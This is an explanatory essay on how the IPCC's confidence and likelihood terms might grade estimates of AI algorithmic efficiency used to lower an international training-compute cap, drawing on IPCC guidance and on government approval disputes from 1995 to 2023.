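# IPCC confidence and likelihood language applied to estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency

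## Why a compute cap depends on an uncertain number

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute cap limits the training compute of a single model. No international cap is in force, but several research groups have proposed one because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and some of those capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

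Such a cap would have to come down over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls, which range from factors of about 3 to 60 a year. A government that had to agree to a new, lower cap would want to know how far to trust the estimate behind it. Climate policy has a similar difficulty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) handles it by having scientists grade their findings in defined terms such as "likely" or "high confidence", and governments approve the summary sentences that contain those terms.

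### What a cap would count

Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an NVIDIA A100, a processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running one for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of processors gives the training compute of a week-long run.

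People disagree about where training ends. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run and leave out the fine-tuning that follows, which in 2024 usually added about 1% to the compute used. That figure is now out of date. Training a model to reason step by step happens after the main run and has become standard among leading developers, and there is too little public data to work out how fast the compute it uses is growing, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

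A compute threshold is any amount of compute that triggers a duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of models above a set threshold must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. A cap is the strictest kind of threshold because it prohibits training the model at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed draft of a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. This cap is low enough to rule out existing open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate at roughly four times the limit.

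Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but they settle on limiting its training compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and an outsider can check it. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, and the cap's effectiveness depends on how closely the two are related.

### How a fixed cap loosens

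Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises when someone finds a better model design or training method, or assembles better training data. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gain, which would make "algorithmic" a poor name.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, yet the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A cap set in 2020 just above GPT-3's training compute would have allowed both models.

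People who propose caps have known this from early on. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan for a single international AI laboratory with a moratorium on advanced work elsewhere, included lowering the threshold over time. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), found the same idea in other treaty proposals. Efficiency gains also affect how long a pause could last. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by members of a group that studied a global pause on frontier training, says one could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as gains in training efficiency.

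Barnett describes two ways those gains weaken a cap. Once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows, governments must lower the cap. As the compute required keeps falling, developers become able to train such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough, and he thinks control through compute would then probably be infeasible.

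The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s (an NVIDIA data-centre chip) unmonitored. At their rated speed, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cap at that level is hard to evade on unmonitored hardware. They need only about a week to perform 10²², so if efficiency gains forced the cap down that far, governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters as well.

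### The arithmetic

Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A run of *C* FLOP that takes place *t* years after that date therefore has an effective compute of

*E* = *C* × *g*^*t*

Suppose governments agree on a cap of *C*₀ at the reference date and want to go on allowing the same effective compute. The cap after *t* years must then be

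*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

Many studies report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. This is the time in which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. If the halving time is *h* months, a year contains 12/*h* halvings, and so

*g* = 2^(12/*h*)

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023. This means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, which writers often round to 3. A yearly factor *g* converts to a halving time in months with the formula *h* = 12/log₂ *g*. A factor of 60 a year gives a halving time of about 2 months, and both figures appear in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

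That last estimate concerns catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Barnett, Scher and Scher's co-authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The top of the range and the 10²⁴ FLOP cap therefore come from the same institute. That is no reason to dismiss the number, but a government opposed to the cap would surely bring up the connection.

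The table applies the formula to a starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle row is there for illustration.

| Yearly factor *g* | Halving time | Cap after 1 year (FLOP) | Cap after 2 years (FLOP) | Cap after 3 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

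The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 20 after one year, 400 after two and 8,000 after three. An error in the yearly factor used to lower the cap compounds in the same way. If governments divide the cap by 3 each year while the true factor is 10, then after two years they are allowing about 11 times the effective compute they agreed on. If they divide by 10 while the true factor is 3, they are allowing about an eleventh of it and banning many models they meant to permit.

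Revising the cap more often helps only if each revision uses a new measurement. If governments reapplied the same wrong *g* every six months, the cap would be just as inaccurate after two years as if they had applied it once a year. They could correct the cap if they checked at each revision how much compute the newest models had needed to pass a fixed test.

The formula holds only if *g* stays constant and is the same for small and large training runs, and neither assumption is certain. It leaves out cheaper chips because they change who can afford a given amount of compute, not what that compute can achieve.

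A harder objection is that constant effective compute may be the wrong target. Heim and Koessler agree that lowering a threshold at the pace of efficiency gains keeps it tied to one level of capability. But governments care about harm, and a given capability may do less harm as society learns to defend against it. They therefore treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, and they also list reasons for raising one. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are safe, or efficiency gains may bring so many small firms and academic groups within the rules that oversight becomes too costly. Heim and Koessler were writing about thresholds that trigger reporting and testing. Their point about defences also applies to a cap, but the cost argument seems weaker there, because a cap is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands,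 including those of small firms.

They also advise regulators against using effective compute as a legal measure for now, because researchers have not agreed on which performance test to tie it to. A cap in plain FLOP is consistent with that advice, since an inspector only has to count operations. But whoever revises the cap still needs a value for *g*, and estimating *g* also requires choosing a performance test.

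### How the IPCC divides the work

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that governments, observer organisations and the panel's Bureau (its chairs and vice-chairs) nominate experts, and the Bureau picks the authors from among them. The authors assess the existing literature and redraft twice, first after comments from experts and then after comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then meet in plenary, with authors present, and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on it, which the IPCC (2024) calls "approval". The long chapters behind the summary get only "acceptance", which means that governments endorse them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating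 the text, so the scientists largely control the wording.

### Findings, recommendations and rules

Three kinds of statement about a cap are easily confused. One is a finding, such as "The compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023." Evidence can support or contradict a finding, and scientists can say how confident they are in it.

"Governments should lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in January" is a recommendation. It depends on a finding about efficiency, but also on choices that measurement cannot settle, such as how much risk to tolerate and how wide a safety margin to leave. People who accept the same value of *g* can therefore recommend very different caps.

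"No one may train a model with more than 10²³ FLOP" becomes a rule when the parties put it into force. A rule is neither true nor false, but developers need to know whether a planned training run would comply with it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues separates recommendations from rules, except when delay would pose a security risk. Normally, a technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can veto them. In the exceptional case, the head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

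The IPCC describes its assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and governments negotiate climate rules separately, under the United Nations climate convention. A government that approves an IPCC summary agrees to a statement of what the science supports, whereas approving a compute cap would mean agreeing to a limit on what people may do. The IPCC's grades were not designed for such limits. A grade such as "high confidence", which scientists had given to an efficiency estimate, could end up attached to a cap that also reflects a political bargain about risk.

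No international review body exists to assess algorithmic efficiency and revise a compute cap, so any account of how one would work is a proposal or an inference. Governments do not seem close to creating one. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but President Trump has since declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Twenty countries and the European Union have called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but neither the US nor China signed, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The existing UN scientific panel imposes no obligations.

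The companies have only made proposals. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a limit would track performance directly and would not loosen as algorithmic efficiency rose. He gave no level or starting date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

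If governments created a review body, they would have to decide how much of the doubt about *g* to show in the text they approved. They could give the cap itself a confidence level or a range, or they could hedge only the efficiency estimate and state the cap as a single number. Hedged wording might weaken the cap by giving a reluctant government grounds to dispute it, or strengthen it by preparing everyone for the next revision.

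## The IPCC's rules for grading certainty

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's rules for grading certainty in four pages, and the panel urged its authors to follow them. The note offers two ways of expressing certainty. Confidence is a grade in words for how well the evidence supports a finding, and likelihood is a word that stands for a range of probabilities. Authors assess the evidence first, and they do not assign a likelihood to every finding.

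### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Suppose a chapter team wants to report that heavy rain has become more frequent in some region. The team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (theory, measurements, models, expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work agree. Ten papers that analyse the same rain gauges would therefore count for less than three that use gauges, satellites and river levels.

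Next the team rates agreement across the scientific community, not just among the people writing the chapter, as low, medium or high. Agreement is different from consistency in the evidence, because a handful of weak studies can all find the same trend while most specialists doubt their method.

What happens next depends on the two ratings:

- With robust evidence and high agreement, the team states a level of confidence or a probability.
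- With only one of those, it does the same if it can. Otherwise it prints the two ratings as they stand, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- With limited evidence and low agreement, it prints the two ratings and goes no further.

These instructions don't cover three combinations, such as medium evidence with medium agreement. Authors should still state a level of confidence for these if they can.

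Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It should increase with evidence and agreement, but no formula turns the ratings for those two into a level. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow different levels for the same pair of ratings, so two careful teams could grade the same literature differently. The team therefore includes a traceable account in the chapter, where it describes the evidence, explains how it reconciled conflicting results and states its assumptions, so that a government that doubts a grade can check the reasoning.

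"Medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance of being right, and none of the five levels is related to the "95% confidence interval" used in statistics. Authors should report findings of low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them. They may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, as the IPCC did in 2007 when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

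When one finding depends on another, the note tells authors to grade the two separately. For example, engineers may know very well what a one-metre rise in sea level would do to a harbour, even if nobody can say when a rise of that size will happen. The effect can then have a high grade even though its cause has a low one.

### The likelihood scale

If the evidence supports a probability, authors can express it with one of the terms below. Seven form the standard scale. The three marked with an asterisk come from the fourth assessment report, and authors may use them where they fit.

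| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these terms nest inside one another. "Likely" covers probabilities from about 66% to 100%, so anything very likely is also likely, and anything virtually certain is both. People who have not seen the table may assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

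The minimum is approximate because the categories have what Mastrandrea and colleagues call "fuzzy" boundaries, so an outcome with a probability of 65% can still count as likely. Calling an outcome likely also implies that all the alternatives together are unlikely.

The middle likelihood term, "about as likely as not", is easy to misuse. It means the chances are roughly even, which takes evidence to establish. A team that doesn't know the chances should report its ratings of evidence and agreement instead. If it can be more precise than the likelihood terms allow, it should give figures, such as 90–95%, or the full distribution.

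### Why likelihood needs high confidence

A probability usually comes from a model or statistical analysis and is only as reliable as that analysis. A team could run a poor model ten thousand times and get a very precise 92%. The precision would come from the number of runs, and the model could still have left out something important.

For this reason, the note generally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which the authors have high or very high confidence, and they then need not state the confidence level. A reader who sees "very likely" without a confidence level in an IPCC summary can assume that the authors also trust the evidence behind it. Authors sometimes give a probability they trust less, because it is still informative, but they must then state the confidence level next to it.

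### Matching the words to what authors know

The note ends with six criteria, lettered A to F, for deciding how to state a finding about a quantity. They range from A, for quantities that scientists barely understand, to F, for those for which they can give a full probability distribution. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern the sea level at one port in 2100.

| Criterion | What authors know | What they attach to the finding | Example |
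|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only | Currents could raise or lower the sea here. |
| B | The direction but not the size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement | The sea will rise. |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement | It will rise by tens of centimetres. |
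| D | A range | Likelihood or probability if possible, otherwise confidence | It will rise by 30 to 90 cm. |
| E | The probability of an event or a range | Likelihood, with high or very high confidence | It will likely rise by 30 to 90 cm. |
| F | A full probability distribution, or several | The curve or its percentiles, with high or very high confidence | There is a 5% chance of more than 110 cm. |

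Authors should give the most informative statement the evidence supports. If they know only the direction of a change, they should report that without inventing a range. They should report a probability distribution when they have a good one, rather than just calling the result "likely".

Under form B, authors must discuss how far they can rule out a change in the opposite direction. Under C, if the result depends heavily on a particular assumption, they must also grade their confidence in that assumption. From D onwards, they must estimate how much structural uncertainty (doubt about whether the model or concept behind the estimate is right) matters. Under D, they must also explain what sets the outer limits of the range, and under F, they must quantify the extremes of the distribution as far as they can.

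D and E overlap, since a range that authors call "likely" fits both. Unlike E, D lets a team publish a range with medium confidence and no probability. This suits a quantity for which several studies give numbers but nobody has a good way of weighing them against each other.

### Known weaknesses of expert groups

Grades depend on judgement, and people misjudge in some predictable ways. Groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it. They also anchor on earlier figures, keeping new estimates too close to old ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. Otherwise the group may never hear an important dissenting view, and its final range may be too narrow.

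People react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so the IPCC advises considering giving both figures. People may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

The warning about structural uncertainty is probably the most important for anyone working with estimates from models. In an earlier version of the guidance, the IPCC (2005) listed its sources as inadequate models, competing concepts, omitted processes, and unclear definitions of the thing being measured. It distinguished structural uncertainty from uncertainty about the values that go into a model, which statistical tests can handle. An ordinary error margin covers uncertain values but is calculated as if the model's structure were right, and experts tend to underestimate how often it isn't. The 2010 note recommends reviewing how earlier ranges have changed. If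 newer estimates keep landing outside the old ranges, the old ranges were too narrow.

Authors should also report on the tails, the unlikely outcomes at either end of a distribution. Risk depends on both how bad an outcome is and how probable it is, so a small chance of disaster can matter more to a government than the most likely result. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, gives an example from before the 2010 note. The IPCC's fourth report did not assess how rapid ice flow could speed up the loss of the polar ice sheets, although it acknowledged the omission. Levees built for a middling projection would be too low if the ice went quickly.

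### Where the rules came from

The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. Only Working Group I used uncertainty language in the first assessment report (1990). Working Group II started using confidence statements in the second report.

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for the IPCC's third assessment report. It included a numerical confidence scale and terms for describing evidence and agreement. Chapter teams interpreted the guidance differently, in ways that made sense to specialists but did not help readers much.

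For the fourth report, the IPCC replaced its earlier guidance with the 2005 note, which kept numerical definitions. "High confidence" meant about 8 chances out of 10 of being correct, and "medium confidence" about 5 out of 10. On a separate likelihood scale, "likely" meant a probability of more than 66%. A claim with an 80% chance of being true could therefore be rated "high confidence" or "likely". Authors were supposed to use confidence for whether an analysis or statement was correct and likelihood for whether an outcome would occur, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the statement is "this outcome will occur".

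In practice, Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II used both confidence and likelihood, and Working Group III used only evidence and agreement.

The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and made six recommendations on uncertainty. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* lists them with the panel's responses. The council recommended that all three working groups describe the state of understanding as Working Group III did, adding probabilities where appropriate. It also asked them to give traceable accounts of their grades, to assign probabilities only to well-defined outcomes backed by enough evidence, and not to use the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vague outcomes. Finally, it recommended printing numbers next to the likelihood terms and, where practical, using formal methods to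 collect expert judgements.

The 2010 note follows most of this advice. It bases every key finding on evidence and agreement, and it assesses the quality and consistency of evidence as well as its quantity, where the older test was quantity alone. It keeps the confidence levels but no longer defines them with numbers. The 2005 note also had the six criteria, but arranged them as a hierarchy that authors went down as far as they felt able. The 2010 note drops the hierarchy because the best form for a finding depends partly on the discipline.

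The fifth and sixth assessment reports both used the 2010 note, and there appears to be no revised version for the seventh assessment cycle, which began in 2023. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop held that February, still cites the note as the source for confidence statements. The paper, which the panel has not endorsed, proposes supplementing the note with more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence and points to GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of scientific evidence. Reviewers using GRADE check for five problems: biased studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, and selective publication of results. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch and colleagues, 2026) explores how this might work for research on climate policy.

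Skea and colleagues also rule out using AI for this task. They argue that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident, and that specialised ones struggle with the reasoning behind IPCC confidence levels.

The IPCC could still revise these rules, as it is due to review its procedures. Governments have not agreed when the seventh set of reports will appear, and they suspended a meeting in Addis Ababa without deciding, according to Gândul's *Următorul raport ONU despre încălzirea globală, în impas*.

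### Climate sensitivity in three reports

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. It is a good test of the rules because the IPCC has assessed it repeatedly, and the estimates have not simply become more precise.

| Report | Best estimate | Likely range | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | about 3°C | 2–4.5°C | very unlikely below 1.5°C; values well above 4.5°C not excluded |
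| Fifth (2013) | none | 1.5–4.5°C (high confidence) | extremely unlikely below 1°C (high confidence); very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence) |
| Sixth (2021) | 3°C | 2.5–4°C (high confidence) | very likely 2–5°C (high confidence in the lower limit, medium in the upper) |

In 2007 the IPCC put a probability on low values of climate sensitivity but not on high ones, because the evidence against a sensitivity below 1.5°C was good, while the evidence against something like 6°C was much weaker. Forcing a symmetrical answer would have hidden the high values, which worried people most.

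Six years later, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report drew on more evidence but gave a wider likely range for climate sensitivity. Studies based on the warming observed since the nineteenth century tended to give lower values than climate models did. The report lowered the bottom of the range from 2°C to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate, explaining in a footnote that the lines of evidence and individual studies did not agree on one. An average of the results would have looked like a central value that the field accepted, when the methods disagreed and nobody had yet established why.

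The 2013 range matched the one that a panel of American scientists gave in 1979, which could suggest anchoring. The 2013 authors gave reasons for the change, including longer temperature records and new estimates of the forces driving the warming, so the old figure may not have influenced them. It is hard to prove either way from the outside, which is a good argument for having authors write down their own views first.

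By 2021 scientists understood much better why the methods had disagreed. The pattern of ocean warming in recent decades had probably held back overall warming, making estimates based on the historical record too low. Evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the historical record, and the climates of the distant past now broadly agreed. The IPCC's 2021 report restored the best estimate and cut the width of the likely range from 3°C to 1.5°C.

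The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity even though the newest climate models had spread further apart, with sensitivities from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Simply reporting the spread of the models would have widened the range. The IPCC still gave the upper limit of 5°C only medium confidence because it could not rule out higher values.

### Why a 90% range can be only "likely"

Groups around the world run their own climate models, and the IPCC collects the results. For its fifth report, it calculated the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the projections for each emissions scenario. In the highest-emissions scenario, that range was 2.6°C to 4.8°C of warming between the end of the twentieth century and the end of the twenty-first.

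Such a range covers 90% of the distribution of model results. On the likelihood scale, 90% is "very likely", but the authors lowered the grade to "likely" to allow for further uncertainties and for differing levels of confidence in the models.

The spread between models does not show how far all of them might be wrong together. Many share ideas and even computer code, and they can all leave out the same process. The real temperature could therefore fall outside the range more often than one time in ten. Calling the range "likely" allows for a chance of up to about one in three that it will.

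That one in three was chosen by judgement rather than calculated. The authors judged that 90% was too high and moved down to the next standard term on the scale. This is crude, but they believed that printing 90% would overstate what they knew. The fourth report handled the same problem differently. Its authors judged that the true figure was likely to lie between 40% below and 60% above the average warming from the main models. The range extended further upwards because warming might cause land and oceans to absorb less carbon dioxide, leaving more of it in the air.

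### Whether the two scales are really separate

Critics have complained for years that the IPCC does not properly explain how confidence differs from likelihood. *Uncertainty* cites the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, who found in 2015 that the concepts of risk and uncertainty behind IPCC reports remained unclear, even though the instructions to authors had become more detailed. *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood 2020) notes similar criticism of the distinctions between the evidence, confidence and likelihood scales.

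Confidence and likelihood both seem to express how strongly to believe something. On one common view of probability, being confident that the sea will rise means giving that outcome a high probability. If that is right, "likely, with medium confidence" assigns a probability to another probability, and IPCC authors ought to combine them into a single number. If confidence is something else, they should be able to explain what it adds and how a government should use it.

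The 2010 note no longer assigns numbers to confidence. In its annexes, the working group co-chairs, who helped write the note, say this prevents people from treating confidence as a subjective probability. Confidence describes how good the basis for a finding is, while likelihood describes the chance of an outcome. Authors determine confidence before they assess likelihood.

Someone who has flipped a coin ten thousand times and seen heads half the time will give it a 50% chance of heads. The same person might give 50% for a bent coin they have never flipped, because they have no reason to favour either side. The probability is the same, but the first estimate rests on far more evidence. John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in 1921 as the "weight" of an argument. The co-chairs' distinction is therefore a real one, and taking away the numbers removed the most obvious overlap in the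 2005 scales.

In practice, authors can still record the same doubt on either scale. In 2013 they lowered the likelihood of the projected range from "very likely" to "likely" because they had doubts about the climate models. In 2021 their doubts were about the upper limit of climate sensitivity, and they lowered the confidence to medium but left the likelihood at "very likely". The fifth report did both for its mid-century projections, which were "likely" ranges with only medium confidence, partly because natural swings in climate matter more over shorter periods.

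A reader comparing two findings can't tell from the likelihood term alone how much the authors have already allowed for a faulty model. "Likely" may include a large allowance in one finding and very little in another, and the reader can find the difference only in the traceable account. Scientists who have time to look it up may not mind. It would matter more to governments that had to turn a range into a single limit, because they could widen their safety margin for a doubt the range already included, or leave that doubt out of the margin because they wrongly assumed the range included it.

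## What governments change when they approve the wording

IPCC authors choose the confidence and likelihood grades, but a sentence reaches the Summary for Policymakers only if no government blocks it. A delegation that dislikes a finding can ask for a different grade, verb or scope, ask for a footnote, or withhold approval until the sentence is removed. Governments have done all of these, sometimes to weaken a finding and sometimes to strengthen it.

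### How a sentence passes

Governments influence the summary long before the approval session. They approve the report's outline and later send written comments on the draft. The draft summary of the 2014 report on climate impacts drew 2,600 comments, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. De Pryck, who observed IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, explains in *Governmental Approval* that authors use the comments to work out which sentences will cause trouble, and that they may censor themselves as a result.

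The session usually lasts a week, or two weeks online. The text is shown on a screen, and delegates ask for changes sentence by sentence. The authors, seated on a podium, defend their wording or suggest something else. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them with the authors to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, they form a "contact group" in a separate room. Two delegates run the group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any text agreed in a huddle or contact group goes back to the full session. When nobody asks to speak, the chair brings down the gavel and the text is approved.

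IPCC approval differs from ordinary treaty negotiation because the report's authors check the wording against the chapters. Hughes explains in *The Politics of Approval* that each sentence must have a basis in the underlying report, and that the authors judge whether a proposed change still fits it. De Pryck adds that changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

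But the authors also need the governments' consent. The panel works by consensus, and when it can't reach one, governments can have differing views recorded under its rules. Governments seldom want their names in the summary itself, so they usually ask for a note in the minutes. They can also agree to delete the disputed sentence, which gives the authors a strong reason to compromise.

In March 2023, Brazil's objection led to an added sentence in an IPCC summary. Delegates were meeting in Interlaken to approve the summary of the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the other reports in the cycle. *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN negotiations, describes an argument over new text on electric vehicles. Brazil said the text ignored countries where biofuels were the most practical alternative. The IPCC's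 chair, Hoesung Lee, offered to record the objection in the minutes, but Brazil said that was not enough. The IPCC authors then added a sentence on biofuels from a summary that governments had already approved, and delegates approved the paragraph.

Authors have some leverage too. De Pryck cites the philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, who recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached an agreement the next day.

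### Changes to the wording

The table gives the wording before and after each of six disputes or queries. In the last row, the earlier wording comes from a 2022 IPCC report, and the authors themselves had changed it.

| Session | Earlier wording | Approved wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "appreciable" human influence | "discernible" human influence |
| April 2007 | "very high confidence" that climate change is affecting many natural systems | evidence "shows" that it is |
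| 2021 | human influence "has warmed the climate system" | it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |
| 2021 | carbon dioxide is at a level "unprecedented" in at least 2 million years | "higher than" at any time in at least 2 million years |
| 2021 | warming is "extremely likely to remain below 2°C" | warming is "extremely unlikely" to exceed 2°C |
| 2023 | emissions "were" higher than in 1990 | emissions "have been estimated to be" higher |

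In 1995 delegates spent two days debating one adjective, settling on "discernible" after major oil-exporting countries objected to "appreciable". The published sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." An influence can be discernible, or detectable, without being appreciable, or large enough to matter. The IPCC did not yet have common uncertainty terms, so delegates had no shared scale for judging the strength of either word. This account of the two days is second-hand, from the climate scientist Michael Mann as retold in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*.

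The April 2007 dispute was over the authors' choice of "very high" confidence. Confidence levels still had numbers then, and "very high" meant at least 9 chances out of 10 of being correct. News reports from the session named China and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents of "very high". The published sentence gives no confidence level and says that observational evidence "shows" that regional climate changes are affecting many natural systems. The objectors may not have gained much, because IPCC authors also omit the confidence level when they consider something a fact. A reader who didn't know about the dispute could easily take the approved sentence as stronger than the version with "very high confidence".

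Two months earlier, governments had approved the finding that most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was "very likely" due to greenhouse gases. The approved sentence has a footnote that reads, "Consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies." Read literally, the footnote adds almost nothing, since every IPCC grade depends on the methods available at the time. Its placement matters more because it is attached to the finding with the greatest political consequences. A reluctant government could later cite it as a reservation, even though the grade remains "very likely".

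### Grades and graded sentences in 2021 and 2023

The 2021 session on the physical science of climate took place online with about 300 delegates. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *54th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-54)* (2021) names the countries on each side of many of the arguments.

Luxembourg wanted the opening finding to say that human influence had "unequivocally" caused the observed warming. Supporters included the Netherlands, France, the UK, Ireland, Jamaica, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed the change. The authors were willing to use "unequivocal", but the compromise also made the claim more precise by replacing "the climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land, where the link to human influence was beyond doubt. Saudi Arabia still objected to the word, and India argued that confidence differed across the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair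 of the session, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after a small editorial change.

The new grade in the 2°C sentence expresses the same probability as the old one, since a 95–100% chance of staying below 2°C is a 0–5% chance of exceeding it. The main dispute was over the same sentence's description of the lowest emissions scenario, in which emissions fall from the 2020s and carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2050. China, Saudi Arabia and India wanted the description removed, most other delegations wanted to keep it, and delegates argued at length about whether it prescribed policy. It ended up in a footnote, so someone who reads only the main text learns the odds but not the conditions they depend on. An estimate of algorithmic efficiency also depends on conditions, such as the performance test behind it, and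 delegates could just as easily move those to a footnote.

Percentages also caused confusion. The draft called greenhouse gases the "main" driver of warming in the lower atmosphere, and the Netherlands wanted "dominant" instead. Saudi Arabia preferred "main" and argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". This argument confused a share with a probability. The authors used "main driver" for something that causes more than half of a change, while "likely" describes the chance that a statement is true. "Very likely the main driver" therefore means a probability of at least 90% that something caused more than half of the change. Saudi Arabia asked for "main driver" to be defined wherever it appeared, and delegates agreed to add a footnote defining it in each section that used it.

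Saint Kitts and Nevis also asked the authors to replace "more than a 50% likelihood" with a standard IPCC term. The authors answered that the phrase meant exactly the same as "more likely than not", and that several countries had earlier asked for the number because policymakers would find it clearer.

Verbs can also indicate what kind of evidence supports a finding. In 2021 Ireland, supported by Saudi Arabia, Tanzania and China, wanted the summary to say that temperature "is projected to" increase instead of "will" increase. The authors kept "will", explaining that the IPCC uses "projected" for results from a group of models and "will" for findings that rest on several lines of evidence.

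The clearest ruling on who controls a grade came in 2023. India and China complained that a sentence about the rapid rise in temperature over the past 50 years lacked context. Ecuador questioned its "high confidence", and India asked to delete it. Lee reminded them that the authors were responsible for qualifiers. Delegates then approved the sentence with its grade unchanged, after Saudi Arabia asked to replace "global warming" with "global surface temperature", the term in the original report.

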